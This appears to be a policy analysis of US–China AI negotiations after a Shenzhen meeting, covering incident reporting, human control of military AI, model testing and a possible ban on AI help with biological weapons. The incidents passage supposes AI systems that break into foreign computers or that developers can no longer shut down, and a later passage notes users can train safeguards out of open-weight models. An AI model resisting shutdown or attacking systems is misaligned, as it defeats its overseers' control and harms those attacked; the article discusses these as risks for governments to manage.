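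The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington announced new restrictions on technology exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The ministry's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later that month. Yet in its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. So export controls have not prevented talks, though neither government has yet had to give up anything valuable to hold them.

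### What the two governments could agree on first

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a modest agenda before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside Xinhua's account, in which Xi speaks more generally of preventing security risks. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

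| Subject | Position after the Shenzhen meeting | What a useful agreement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a channel | A list of incidents, a deadline for reporting them, and a duty on companies to tell their governments |
| Military use | Agreement in principle, by Bessent's account | A definition of a major military action |
| Testing | An exchange of good practice, which Bessent expected | Common tests and a way to compare results |
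| Biological weapons | No joint rule announced | National laws against releasing models that give serious help with such weapons |

Incidents are the easiest place to start, because the two governments have already agreed to talk about them and neither gives up much by warning the other. An early agreement could cover AI systems that break into computers in the other country and systems that their developers can no longer shut down. Each government could promise to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about such an incident, without revealing how the model works.

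The two governments need to agree on which models to test before they can agree on the tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected them to begin with basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model. A definition based on computing power would soon be out of date, while one based on abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, would last longer. Each side would then have to trust the other's tests or repeat them.

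A ban on AI help with biological weapons would be the first real limit on companies. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and neither would gain if a terrorist started an epidemic. Developers would lose very little revenue. Each government could check part of the other's compliance from home, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. Testing closed models would require access through the developer, but no inspector would have to enter a foreign data centre.

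Such a ban would restrict Chinese companies more, because they release more of the leading open-weight models. Users can train the safeguards out of such a model, so its developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge before release or keep the model closed. Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, such as help with testing methods, which American officials could give without selling China any chips.

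A shared limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be much harder. Each side would need evidence from inside the other's laboratories, and Trump has ruled that out for as long as he thinks America is ahead. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so they will probably spend most of the meeting on tariffs, chips and minerals.
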